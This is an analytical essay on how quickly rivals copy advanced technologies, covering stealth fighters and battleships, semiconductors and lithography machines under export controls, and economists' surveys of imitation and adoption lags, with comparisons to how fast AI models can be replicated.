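1. Weapons have become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million.
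2. Components can interfere with one another, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of components.
3. To find and correct these faults, a copier needs its own laboratories, test sites and specialists. Civilian industry can no longer supply them. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering a good aircraft engine within a year of starting.
4. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, as in the design of nuclear weapons, and large organizations hold it collectively. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could supply only a fraction of what they knew.
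5. A copier therefore has to repeat much of the original trial and error, and espionage and reverse engineering save it less than they once did.

Arithmetic supports the second step. Three hundred parts form about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion, so a thousand times as many parts form a million times as many pairs. Gilli and Gilli overstate this growth by calling it exponential. Most pairs of parts also never affect each other.

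The last step is harder to establish. Cheung and his colleagues cite a 1985 CIA estimate that stolen Western technology could shorten Soviet weapons research by up to two years for projects already well under way and up to five years for those at an early stage. Five years would be a quarter of a 20-year project, and espionage probably saved a similar share of the time on the Soviet atomic bomb. In their Washington Post article, Gilli and Gilli write that stolen information helps most when the thief is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left. The CIA's figures suggest that early thefts save more time, though a late theft may make more difference to whether the project succeeds.

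### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought*, which had the firepower of two or three older ships. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. Germany still built comparable ships within three to five years, with help from civilian industry. The steelmaker Krupp supplied better armour than Britain's, and the chemical industry supplied more powerful propellant for the guns. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit their targets.

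The second case is China's attempt to match the American F-22, a stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China had far more help than Germany. Its hackers gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had come down in Serbia in 1999. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 20 years after work began, which is about as long as the F-22 had taken. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 clearly inferior because it was easier to detect from the side and rear, had weaker engines and still had problems with its flight software.

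They also compare the cost of a J-20 ($100–120 million) with that of an F-22 ($143 million). They call this a saving of 14–20%, but their figures imply 16–30%. Neither saving is large given how much China had stolen, although price comparisons between China and the United States are very rough.

China's experience was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, while the United States had already built the F-117. China therefore advanced further in the same 20 years, so it could still have benefited from copying despite the equal development times.

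| Copy | What the follower had | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet RD-45, from the Nene | Working engines | Order in 1946 to service in the MiG-15 in 1949 | 3 years |
| Soviet Tu-4, from the B-29 | Three aircraft | Stalin's order in 1945 to service in 1949 | 4 years |
| German answer to *Dreadnought* | Strong civilian industry and some intelligence | From the British ship's commissioning in 1906 | 3–5 years |
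| Chinese WS-9, from the Spey | Licence, machines and training | Agreement in 1975 to certification in 2003 | 28 years |
| Chinese J-20, rival to the F-22 | Stolen designs, a crashed F-117 and Russian engines | F-22's entry into service in 2005 to the J-20's in 2017 | 12 years, to a weaker aircraft |

These cases fit the argument, but both slow ones are Chinese, so we can't tell from the table how much of the delay came from complexity and how much from China's particular difficulties. Soviet experience helps a little because it allows a comparison within one country. In the 1960s and 1970s the Soviet Union stole plans of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, but Gilli and Gilli report that Soviet metallurgy was not good enough to use them properly. The Soviet airliner flew two months before Concorde, but it carried passengers for less than a year.

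### The critics

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars Gilli and Gilli set out to refute, had written that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable", so that armed forces could quickly reverse-engineer one another's systems. Gilli and Gilli answer that technologies such as stealth often have no commercial use, and that a good civilian manufacturer lacks the skills and equipment to copy them. Later that year, the two sides continued their debate about imitation by rising powers in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), published in the same journal as the original article.

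Another political scientist, Robert Farley, objected that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies while the F-22 did not, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). The objection is serious because a new arrangement of familiar parts should be easier to copy in any period. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Farley added that much of the military technology that matters, such as cruise missiles, is much easier to master than a stealth fighter. A country may not need to copy an aircraft carrier if it can sink one with missiles. Mauro Gilli conceded to Gady that such weapons are often much cheaper than their targets, but pointed out that China was building carriers and fighters as well.

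Farley also noted that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli reply in the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that the slow spread of stealth supports their case. A Soviet physicist had published the theory behind it in 1962, and American professors had been publishing technical findings since the 1980s. Yet 30 years after the first American stealth aircraft entered service, no other country had a bomber like the B-2 or a fighter equal to the F-22. They add that being second is worth little when radar operators can exploit any small defect.

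Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in the past decade, but still could not explain why its most advanced one had exploded in a ground test. He was answering the most common objection, that a determined government will find a way.

### China's progress since 2019

That engine, the WS-15, first flew on a J-20 in 2022, about 25 years after China began developing it. By then China was already fitting J-20s with versions of the WS-10 instead of Russian engines. In December 2024 two new Chinese tailless combat aircraft were seen flying, before the United States had shown a comparable fighter in public. An American analysis reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes China's effort to field its own stealth aircraft as "rapid".

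China still lagged in some areas. Holderness and colleagues found that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones, and put the historical lag in engines at roughly 30 years. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), an opinion piece, suggested that the J-20 might be as visible to radar as the Super Hornet, a non-stealth American fighter. It added that China's planned stealth bomber, the H-20, had not entered service, while by its count the United States had fielded the B-2 without a rival for 27 years. Outsiders can only estimate how visible the J-20 is, and the piece was arguing that the threat was exaggerated.

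Gilli and Gilli were therefore right that stolen designs would not let China catch up quickly, but their article is a poor guide to how long the American lead will last. They never claimed that China was bound to fail. Some buyers may also not need a fighter equal to the American F-35. Asia Sentinel's *China's Copycat Fighter* argues that a newer Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35, could sell abroad because it is cheap and a "good enough" substitute.

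### AI models compared with engines

Training a frontier model resembles building a modern engine in some ways. It takes long practice, and the data, model design and the software linking thousands of chips all affect one another. Small errors can also accumulate, as they did in the speedrun tests when an AI agent had to build on its own earlier work.

But fewer people hold the knowledge in AI. The core teams behind GPT-3 and OPT-175B had 25 people or fewer, while thousands of engineers worked on the F-35. AI laboratories have grown since then, but an AI developer that hires ten experienced people from a rival probably still gains a larger share of the rival's know-how than an aircraft maker would. General skills also transfer more easily to AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, much as Rolls-Royce made cars before it made aircraft engines.

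The largest difference is that nobody has to manufacture a model. A copy of the weights is exact, so whoever downloads or steals them avoids the problems with metals and tolerances that delayed China's engines. Like the Nenes that Britain sold, the weights work at once without revealing how their maker produced them. But unlike the buyer of an engine, a follower can also train the weights further or use the model's answers to train its own model.

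AI models are also usually faster to test than engines. A developer can score a new model in hours or days, while an engine fault may appear only after long use, and correcting it can require new parts and tools. AI developers lose some of this advantage at the largest scale, where one training run can take weeks. Small trials can also mislead them, as DeepSeek's early tests of its reasoning method on small models could have.

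Slight flaws matter less in most uses of AI than in stealth aircraft. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar, whereas a slightly weaker model can still write useful software. Long hacking attacks are more like stealth aircraft in this respect, because small errors add up.

If stolen information helps most when the thief can almost build the technology already, AI followers are well placed to use it. The strongest are months behind the leaders, not decades, and already have experienced staff, so a stolen description of one training method might be all they lack.

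Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, doubt that AI gives countries without an established arms industry an easy way around their disadvantage. Their argument applies better to weapons that contain AI than to the models themselves, because the weapons still need airframes, sensors and long testing. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz distinguishes between achieving a technical breakthrough and getting a government to use it. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs first but that China will adopt them faster, despite reaching them later.

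Making chips is the part of AI development that most resembles building a modern jet engine, because it requires specialized factories, extreme precision and years of practice.

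## Semiconductors: copying chips and the machines that make them

When Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, announced the transistor in mid-1948, rivals in Europe had working copies within weeks. China has spent years trying to reproduce the machines that print today's smallest circuits, and its prototype had still made no chips by August 2026. Copying now takes longer mainly because chips have become much harder to manufacture.

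### Bell's transistor

A transistor is a tiny switch and amplifier made of a semiconductor, a material whose conductivity engineers can control. Hoeren, Guadagno and Wunsch-Vincent (2015), in *Breakthrough Technologies*, report that the Dutch company Philips had a working transistor a week after Bell's announcement. Three British companies had their own within six weeks, helped by Britain's wartime work on semiconductors for radar.

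In 1952 all American manufacturers together made only about 8,400 transistors a month. That April, Bell taught its production methods to more than 100 engineers and scientists from 40 companies, in a nine-day course that included a tour of a transistor factory. Companies paid $25,000 to take part, which they could deduct from later royalties. People in the industry called the published proceedings "Ma Bell's Cookbook".

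AT&T had a reason to be generous, because the US government had opened an antitrust case against its manufacturing arm in 1949. The 1956 settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents for free. AT&T had also agreed with the military to license only companies in NATO countries, but that limit can't have been strict. Japan's Sony acquired the patents and released a transistor radio in August 1955, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

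The cookbook had gaps. John Saby of General Electric complained that Bell's Gordon Teal published papers on growing semiconductor crystals but left out details that others needed. Outsiders had to work these out or beg Bell for a crystal. Teal then moved to Texas Instruments, which in 1954 sold the first silicon transistors. These worked at higher temperatures than the usual germanium ones, and Texas Instruments had no competitor for three years.

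The British lag grew with the switch to silicon. A factory in Britain was making Bell's original type of transistor in 1952, a year after AT&T began. But Ferranti, the first British company to sell a range of silicon transistors, did so only in 1958, four years after Texas Instruments. Ferranti used a method that Bell had taught at another symposium in 1956.

### Lags between countries, 1950–75

In his 1971 book *International Diffusion of Technology*, the economist John Tilton found that Britain, France, Germany and Japan each began producing new semiconductor devices, on average, roughly two to three years after the first producer, which was nearly always American. McNicol (1974), in *Book Reviews*, considered the book's attention to national borders its main novelty.

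Lake (1976), in *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied Britain more closely. For 20 innovations, the average delay between the American launch and the first British production was 1.4 years. For 12 major ones, he also compared how long British-based and American-based firms took to sell the new device in Britain, averaging the first three firms of each kind:

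| Period | British-based firms | American-based firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–58 | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 1959–63 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 1964–68 | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 1969–75 (one device) | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |

After 1958 the American firms were only two to eight months faster, although many had better access to the technology. Much of the two-year lag was therefore probably due to the British market rather than to not knowing how to make the device. The American armed forces bought silicon chips early and paid well for them, while British manufacturers mostly sold to radio and television makers, who were content with germanium.

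The first date of production also doesn't show how far British firms fell behind afterwards. Lake found that they kept responding within about two years but offered a shrinking share of the products based on each innovation. They had few local suppliers. In the early 1980s the very pure chemicals that chip factories need cost three to four times as much in Britain as in the United States, and British firms often had to import their silicon. Even Texas Instruments' British factory lost money for over a year on the planar process, the basis of modern chips, despite considerable help from its American parent.

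In 1977 the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, said that chip companies in the United States copied one another quickly because staff changed employers and firms were reluctant to sue.

### Why one working chip is not enough

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a thin disc of silicon, and specks of dust or flaws in the material ruin some of them. The share that works is the yield. Lake gives a simple formula for it:

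Y = e^(−DA),

where D is the average number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. Suppose a factory averages 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A phone chip of 1 square centimetre then has a yield of 90%, and an AI chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 45%. At 0.3 defects, the phone chip still has a yield of 74%, but the AI chip's falls to 9%. Actual yields tend to be somewhat better than the formula predicts, and designers can build in spare circuits, but large chips suffer most from a factory's faults.

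A follower can therefore show a working chip long before it can make that chip at a tolerable cost. Much of the skill comes with practice. The industry's own yields rose from under 1% in 1960 to 10% in 1965, 40% in 1970 and over 80% in 1975, according to Lake.

### Soviet copies

The Soviet Union could design its own computers, but in 1967 its government decided to build a family compatible with IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Compatibility gave Soviet users access to a large stock of existing software. The first machines left the factory in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the successor, System/370.

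Soviet engineers also copied Western chips by taking them apart layer by layer, photographing each layer under a microscope and redrawing the circuit. But the photographs did not show how hot the furnaces had been, how pure the gases were or how the factory had kept dust out. Soviet suppliers struggled to provide clean materials and precise equipment, so the Soviet Union also bought Western manufacturing equipment illegally through front companies.

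By the mid-1980s, Soviet copies of Intel's processors were about five years behind the originals. The American government reported in 1985 that Western equipment and know-how had helped cut the overall Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in a decade. The Reagan administration was then arguing for tighter export controls, so it had a motive to stress how much the Soviet Union had gained.

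Copying kept the Soviet Union behind because the originals kept improving. A manufacturer can't start copying a chip until it has a sample, so if it then needs five years to reach production, its first chips use a five-year-old design. If it makes the same chip for another five years, the design is ten years old by the end. The number of transistors on a leading chip was doubling about every two years, so a new chip had nearly six times as many as one designed five years earlier. To get ahead, Soviet engineers would have had to stop copying and design chips for the equipment they would have five years later, as American engineers did.

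An AI developer that distils a rival's model faces a milder version of this problem. It can start collecting the model's outputs within a day of a release, as MiniMax did with Claude, but it needs weeks or months to use them.

### What CoCom delayed

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, including computers and chipmaking equipment, but each government enforced the lists against its own exporters, so the embargo was only as effective as the weakest member's enforcement. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for submarine propellers, with control systems from a Norwegian company, and the sales became known only years later. CoCom closed in 1994.

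Britain offers a rough comparison, since British firms had licences, foreign suppliers and no embargo. They followed the Americans by about two years, while the Soviet Union took five or more. The difference of roughly three years can't all be due to CoCom, because Soviet factories also had to meet production quotas, had little civilian demand and seldom dealt directly with foreign customers. The two lags also come from different decades. The embargo probably mattered most for manufacturing equipment, which the Soviet Union could get only in small lots and without the maker's engineers to install and repair it.

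### China's chips

China's position is different because it built its chip industry largely on imported machines. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, began volume production of 14-nanometre chips in 2019, five years after Intel. (These labels name a generation of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.) SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre chips by 2022, four years after Taiwan's TSMC. In late 2025 Huawei sold a phone with an even more advanced SMIC processor, but its circuits were still less dense than those TSMC had been making since 2020.

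The lag in the product was already about four to six years before the main American controls began in October 2022, so the controls did not create it. It has stayed there since, and the controls may have stopped it from shrinking.

Huawei also designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) put them about four years behind the best American ones. That figure understates how far Chinese manufacturing lags, because TSMC had made many of the dies (the pieces of silicon that go into a finished chip). A Chinese company acting for Huawei had ordered about 3 million of them, in breach of the export rules. RAND estimated that together they would provide as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023.

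Domestic output was much smaller. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At that rate, Huawei would have needed over seven years to make as many chips as the TSMC dies could supply, given that its best chip then, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies. Kessler was defending the controls, and other estimates were higher. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, though some of those could contain TSMC dies.

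According to press reports in early 2025, the yield of Huawei's AI chips was around 40%, double the figure a year earlier. Because SMIC lacks the newest machines, it has to print its finest patterns in several overlapping exposures, each of which adds time, cost and another chance of a defect. Higher yields would let it produce more usable chips with the same machines.

### China's lithography machines

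Those machines do lithography, which means projecting the pattern of a circuit onto silicon with light. Two kinds matter here, and the Dutch company ASML dominates both:

- Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines shine light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a film of water. They can print 28-nanometre-class chips in one exposure and 7-nanometre ones in several.
- Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and print much finer patterns at once. A laser strikes droplets of molten tin, which give off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and directs the light with mirrors.

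In July 2026 a state-backed company in Shanghai was reported to have started series production of immersion machines. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relays an account from two people familiar with the programme that SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers were due to receive the first ones that year. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not produce such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

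The forecast may still prove right, because a first delivery is far short of commercial scale. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes the programme as only moving towards "limited commercial deployment". ASML began selling immersion machines in the mid-2000s, so China was about 20 years behind even at the first delivery.

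China is at an earlier stage with EUV. A Reuters investigation, summarized by TrendForce (2025) in December, described a prototype completed in early 2025 using parts from older ASML machines and, reportedly, help from former ASML engineers. The prototype had produced EUV light but no working chips. The government's target for chips was 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

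Even with parts and experienced people, China has not solved the problem of the mirrors. ASML itself has only one supplier for some of them, Germany's Zeiss. heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* says that if a mirror were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car, and that Chinese suppliers cannot yet match that smoothness. China has been salvaging components and buying others second-hand through middlemen, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. That may be enough for one prototype, but a production line needs a steady supply. The project also isolates its teams from one another for secrecy, which probably makes it harder to find faults involving several parts of the machine.

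In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Its output was 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts for volume production. Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that China was publicizing prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless.

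ASML's history supports the sceptics. It delivered its first test machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers did not use EUV in volume until 2019. If China took the same 13 years, counting from early 2025, it would reach volume use in 2038. China should be faster because it knows which approach worked and has ASML parts to study, but it also has to develop its own suppliers, whereas ASML could buy from existing ones.

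The table gives the lag for the chips and for the machines separately:

| Technology | Leader | China | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-nanometre chips | 2014 | 2019 | 5 years |
| 7-nanometre chips, printed with imported machines | 2018 | 2022 | 4 years |
| Immersion DUV machines | Mid-2000s | First deliveries due in 2026 | About 20 years |
| Chips printed with the country's own or an ally's EUV machines | 2019 | 2028 (target) to 2030 (sources' estimate) | 9–11 years, if the dates hold |

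### The record of American controls

The restriction on EUV machines has been the most effective control. RAND dates it to 2018, before China had received any, and seven years later China had only the prototype. It is also the simplest to enforce, because only ASML makes the machines, each is enormous, and buyers depend on the company to keep them running. SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips without EUV, but at a higher cost and in smaller numbers.

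AI chips have repeatedly reached China despite US export controls. The October 2022 rules set limits on performance and on how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia slowed the connections on its existing chips and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800 until the US government closed this loophole a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

Advance warning let Chinese companies stockpile high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. News of planned limits on this memory leaked in July 2024, and by the time they took effect that December, the companies had bought enough for the next few years, according to RAND. Some also built bridges connecting restricted factories to neighbouring ones that could still import equipment.

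Smuggling seems to have mattered less than the TSMC orders. RAND wrote that even the highest estimates were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later gave a central estimate of about 140,000 for 2024 alone, within a very wide range. Even that is far fewer than the 3 million dies.

Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The rules mainly govern where a chip goes, and a customer in Beijing can use one in Malaysia without importing it. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote access.

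The US has both tightened and loosened its export rules. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration scrapped it in May. In April 2025 the government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but it reversed the decision in July and then agreed to take 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%, and formal rules followed in January 2026. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying either chip because they wanted them to use domestic ones. These changes make it hard to estimate how much delay a stable set of rules would have caused.

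### Years for chips, months for models

Chinese chipmakers trail by years and Chinese AI models by months, largely because Chinese model developers don't have to use chips made in China. DeepSeek could use Nvidia's, and Huawei's customers could use dies from Taiwan. The lag in chipmaking depends on what Chinese factories can produce, while the lag in models depends on all the chips Chinese developers can buy, stockpile, smuggle or rent. An export control can therefore hold back SMIC for years but delay DeepSeek by only a few months.

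RAND compares chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or serve many customers. Likewise, a country short of chips can concentrate them on one important training run and still have too few for experiments, many competing laboratories, or millions of users.

RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but on Epoch AI's index they trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of that year. The gap had narrowed considerably since 2023, while the chip controls were in force. This doesn't show that the controls had no effect on models, because without them the gap might have closed completely.

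The effect may also come later. If the largest training runs keep growing, Chinese developers will need ever larger clusters to make up for weaker chips. RAND estimates that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and the Huawei chips would use more energy and need more engineering work to run together. Stockpiled chips also become poorer substitutes with each new generation of American chips.

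## Surveys and statistics on imitation across many technologies

The atomic bomb, the stealth fighter and the lithography machine are among the hardest things anyone has tried to copy, so the time it took to copy them may not be typical. Economists have also studied imitation across dozens of more ordinary products. Several of the best-known figures come from Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who surveyed American companies about their research and their rivals.

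### How soon rivals knew and how long they took to copy

In 1985 Mansfield estimated how quickly technical information leaks out, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned the details of a new product or process, including how it worked, within about a year. By these figures, if a product takes three years to develop, rivals will know about the project at least 18 months before the launch, so some imitators can start work well before any public demonstration.

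Companies took longer to copy a new product than to find out about it. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published figures for 48 new products from companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators needed about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its money. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, counts imitation time from the start of the imitator's own research until its product goes on sale. The cost covers everything from that research to the pilot plant, factory equipment and first marketing.

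The 70% figure covers only the time spent developing the copy, while the replication lag also depends on when the imitator starts. If the original took five years to develop, a copy would take three and a half. A rival that starts a year before the original's launch would have its copy on sale two and a half years after the launch. A rival that waits two years after the launch to see whether the product sells would have its copy on sale five and a half years after the launch.

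Products also varied widely around these averages. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reports that for about half the products, the imitator either needed less than 40% of the innovator's time or took longer than the innovator. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that its patents did not disclose. By Cottier's estimates, Meta's OPT-175B took 85% as long to build as GPT-3 but needed only about 12% as much spending on compute.

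Patents often did not stop imitators. The companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, or by about 30% for prescription drugs. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch.

### A survey of 130 industries

Mansfield's 48 products came from only four industries. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers estimated how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market, a standard closer to an adequate substitute than to an exact match. The table sorts 129 of these industries by their managers' median estimate for new products.

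| Kind of new product | Up to 1 year | 1–3 years | Over 3 years | Not possible in time to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Typical, patented | 44 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |

Managers most often answered that duplicating a major innovation would take one to three years, with or without a patent. Tilton found a lag between countries in semiconductors of two to three years, which is in the same range. Managers most often thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation at all, compared with six to ten for a typical one. These times therefore apply to a few well-equipped rivals, and are little help in estimating how long everyone else would wait.

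The answers are opinions, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. Levin and his colleagues surveyed only publicly traded firms, which left out most small start-ups. Still, their results roughly agree with Mansfield's. *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), a study of Swiss firms, also found that patents tend to make copying slower and more expensive.

### Why knowing was not enough

Rivals usually knew how a product worked within a year but needed one to three years to duplicate a major one, partly because they needed more than information. A complete description of a rival's new plastic could save a chemical company some experiments, but the company would still have to build a pilot plant and a factory, order equipment and find customers.

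Rivals also found it easier to learn about products than about the methods of making them. Levin and colleagues asked managers to rate ways of learning about a competitor's technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Taking a competitor's product apart scored 4.8 for learning about new products but 4.1 for new processes, since a rival can buy the product but usually can't inspect the factory. Hiring the innovator's researchers scored about 4 for both.

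Independent research scored highest as a way of learning about somebody else's work, at 5.0 for products and 4.8 for processes. A company that does its own research can make more sense of what it hears about other companies' work. Mansfield found similarly that countries that spent more on research in an industry began making its new products sooner, even when the products were invented elsewhere.

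AI developers face some of the same obstacles. Any customer can examine the product, a model's answers, but outsiders mostly have to guess at the process used to train it. But a developer that already has enough chips doesn't need to build a factory for each new model, so it should be able to go from knowing how a model was made to having a copy faster than a chemical company could. Turning the copy into a product may still take time, as Anthropic apparently found with its first reasoning model.

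### Whether imitation has become faster

Competitors began entering new markets much sooner during the twentieth century. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long after commercial introduction later competitors began to enter the markets for 46 major new products in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the change to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, and some of it to growing markets.

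Forty-six products over a century is fewer than five per decade, so a few unusual products could shift the average for any one period. Entry is also a low standard, because a competitor's first product may be much worse than the original. If a product had few buyers in its early years, competitors may have had the skill to make it but stayed out because demand was low.

This trend seems to contradict Gilli and Gilli, who argue that advanced weapons have become harder to copy, but both findings can be true because they concern different followers. Agarwal and Gort measure the time until any company enters a commercial market, while Gilli and Gilli ask when a particular country can equal the world's best fighter jet. The managers' survey also suggests that complexity can protect a product even without strong patents. Guided missiles and some industrial machinery were very expensive to duplicate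 although patents gave them little protection, which Levin and colleagues attribute to the products' complexity.

Technology also began to cross borders sooner, often within a single company. Mansfield reported that about 75% of the technologies American multinationals transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries between 1969 and 1978 were less than five years old, compared with about 27% earlier in the 1960s.

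### Making a technology and using it

A country can use telephones for decades without being able to make them, and a company can go without a proven machine that it could buy. Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal mining, steel, railways and brewing to start using important new techniques. They adopted a technique sooner if it was profitable and later if it needed a large investment.

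The longest lags in this literature are for the use of a technology. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. National records rarely go back to the first use, so Comin and Hobijn inferred its date from the shape of later growth. In their model, use of a technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where use is still rising steeply must have started later than one where growth has levelled off. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), applies this method to steam and motor merchant ships and dates their adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method does not show whether Nigeria could build such ships.

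The method often fails to produce a usable estimate. In the 2008 version, Comin and Hobijn kept only 836 of 1,278 estimates, because the rest were too imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. They also found that the adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Part of that acceleration could arise because the data end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 could not show a lag of more than 20 years, however long the last countries took to adopt it.

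Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to newer technologies and found an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. Some of their averages are:

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
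| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Electric vehicles and personal computers have the same starting year but very different lags. Fink and his colleagues date the electric vehicle from a General Motors prototype, so its 37-year lag includes a long period when hardly anyone had a good reason to buy one. The internet's six-year lag may be the closest precedent for AI services, although AI services could spread faster because their users are already online.

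A country may also adopt a technology early and then use little of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates separately when each of 25 technologies reached a country and how intensively people there used it. With a similar method, Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The figure for 4G was 135%, but it is based on how many people live within reach of a network rather than how many use it.

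These national averages are more useful for predicting AI's economic effects than for predicting misuse. A country's economy changes only when many people use a technology, but one capable group may be enough to carry out a serious attack.

### Money and organization in military innovation

Armed forces can also own a new technology long before they use it well. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Under this adoption-capacity theory, innovations that cost more per unit or require more reorganization spread more slowly and to fewer states. A state that can't meet those demands can instead counter the innovation, form alliances or move towards neutrality, according to Horowitz's dissertation, also called *The diffusion of military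 power*. A state that hasn't copied a weapon may therefore have decided that it didn't need to.

A state's money is much easier to measure than its capacity to change. Horowitz tested the theory on suicide bombing, which is cheap but may demand a lot of an armed group's organization, and he used a group's age as a sign of how rigid it was. His critics, in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, argued that size would be a better guide. The theory could therefore make opposite predictions about a small group that had existed for decades, because it would count as rigid by his measure and flexible by theirs.

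If the theory applies to AI, open-weight models remove much of the financial obstacle but leave the organizational one. An army or a hospital has to retrain people and change its procedures before it benefits much from a new model. A criminal gang with five members has far less to reorganize, so it may use the same model sooner.

### The technologies missing from the samples

Most of these studies cover technologies that reached the market, and several favour those that succeeded. Mansfield and his co-authors chose products that companies had recently introduced, which excluded anything a company had abandoned. For 14 of the 48 products, no imitator had yet appeared, so the innovator estimated what imitation would take. The finding that rivals imitated 60% of patented products within four years excludes products that failed. Fink and his colleagues chose major technologies that both rich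 and poor countries had widely adopted.

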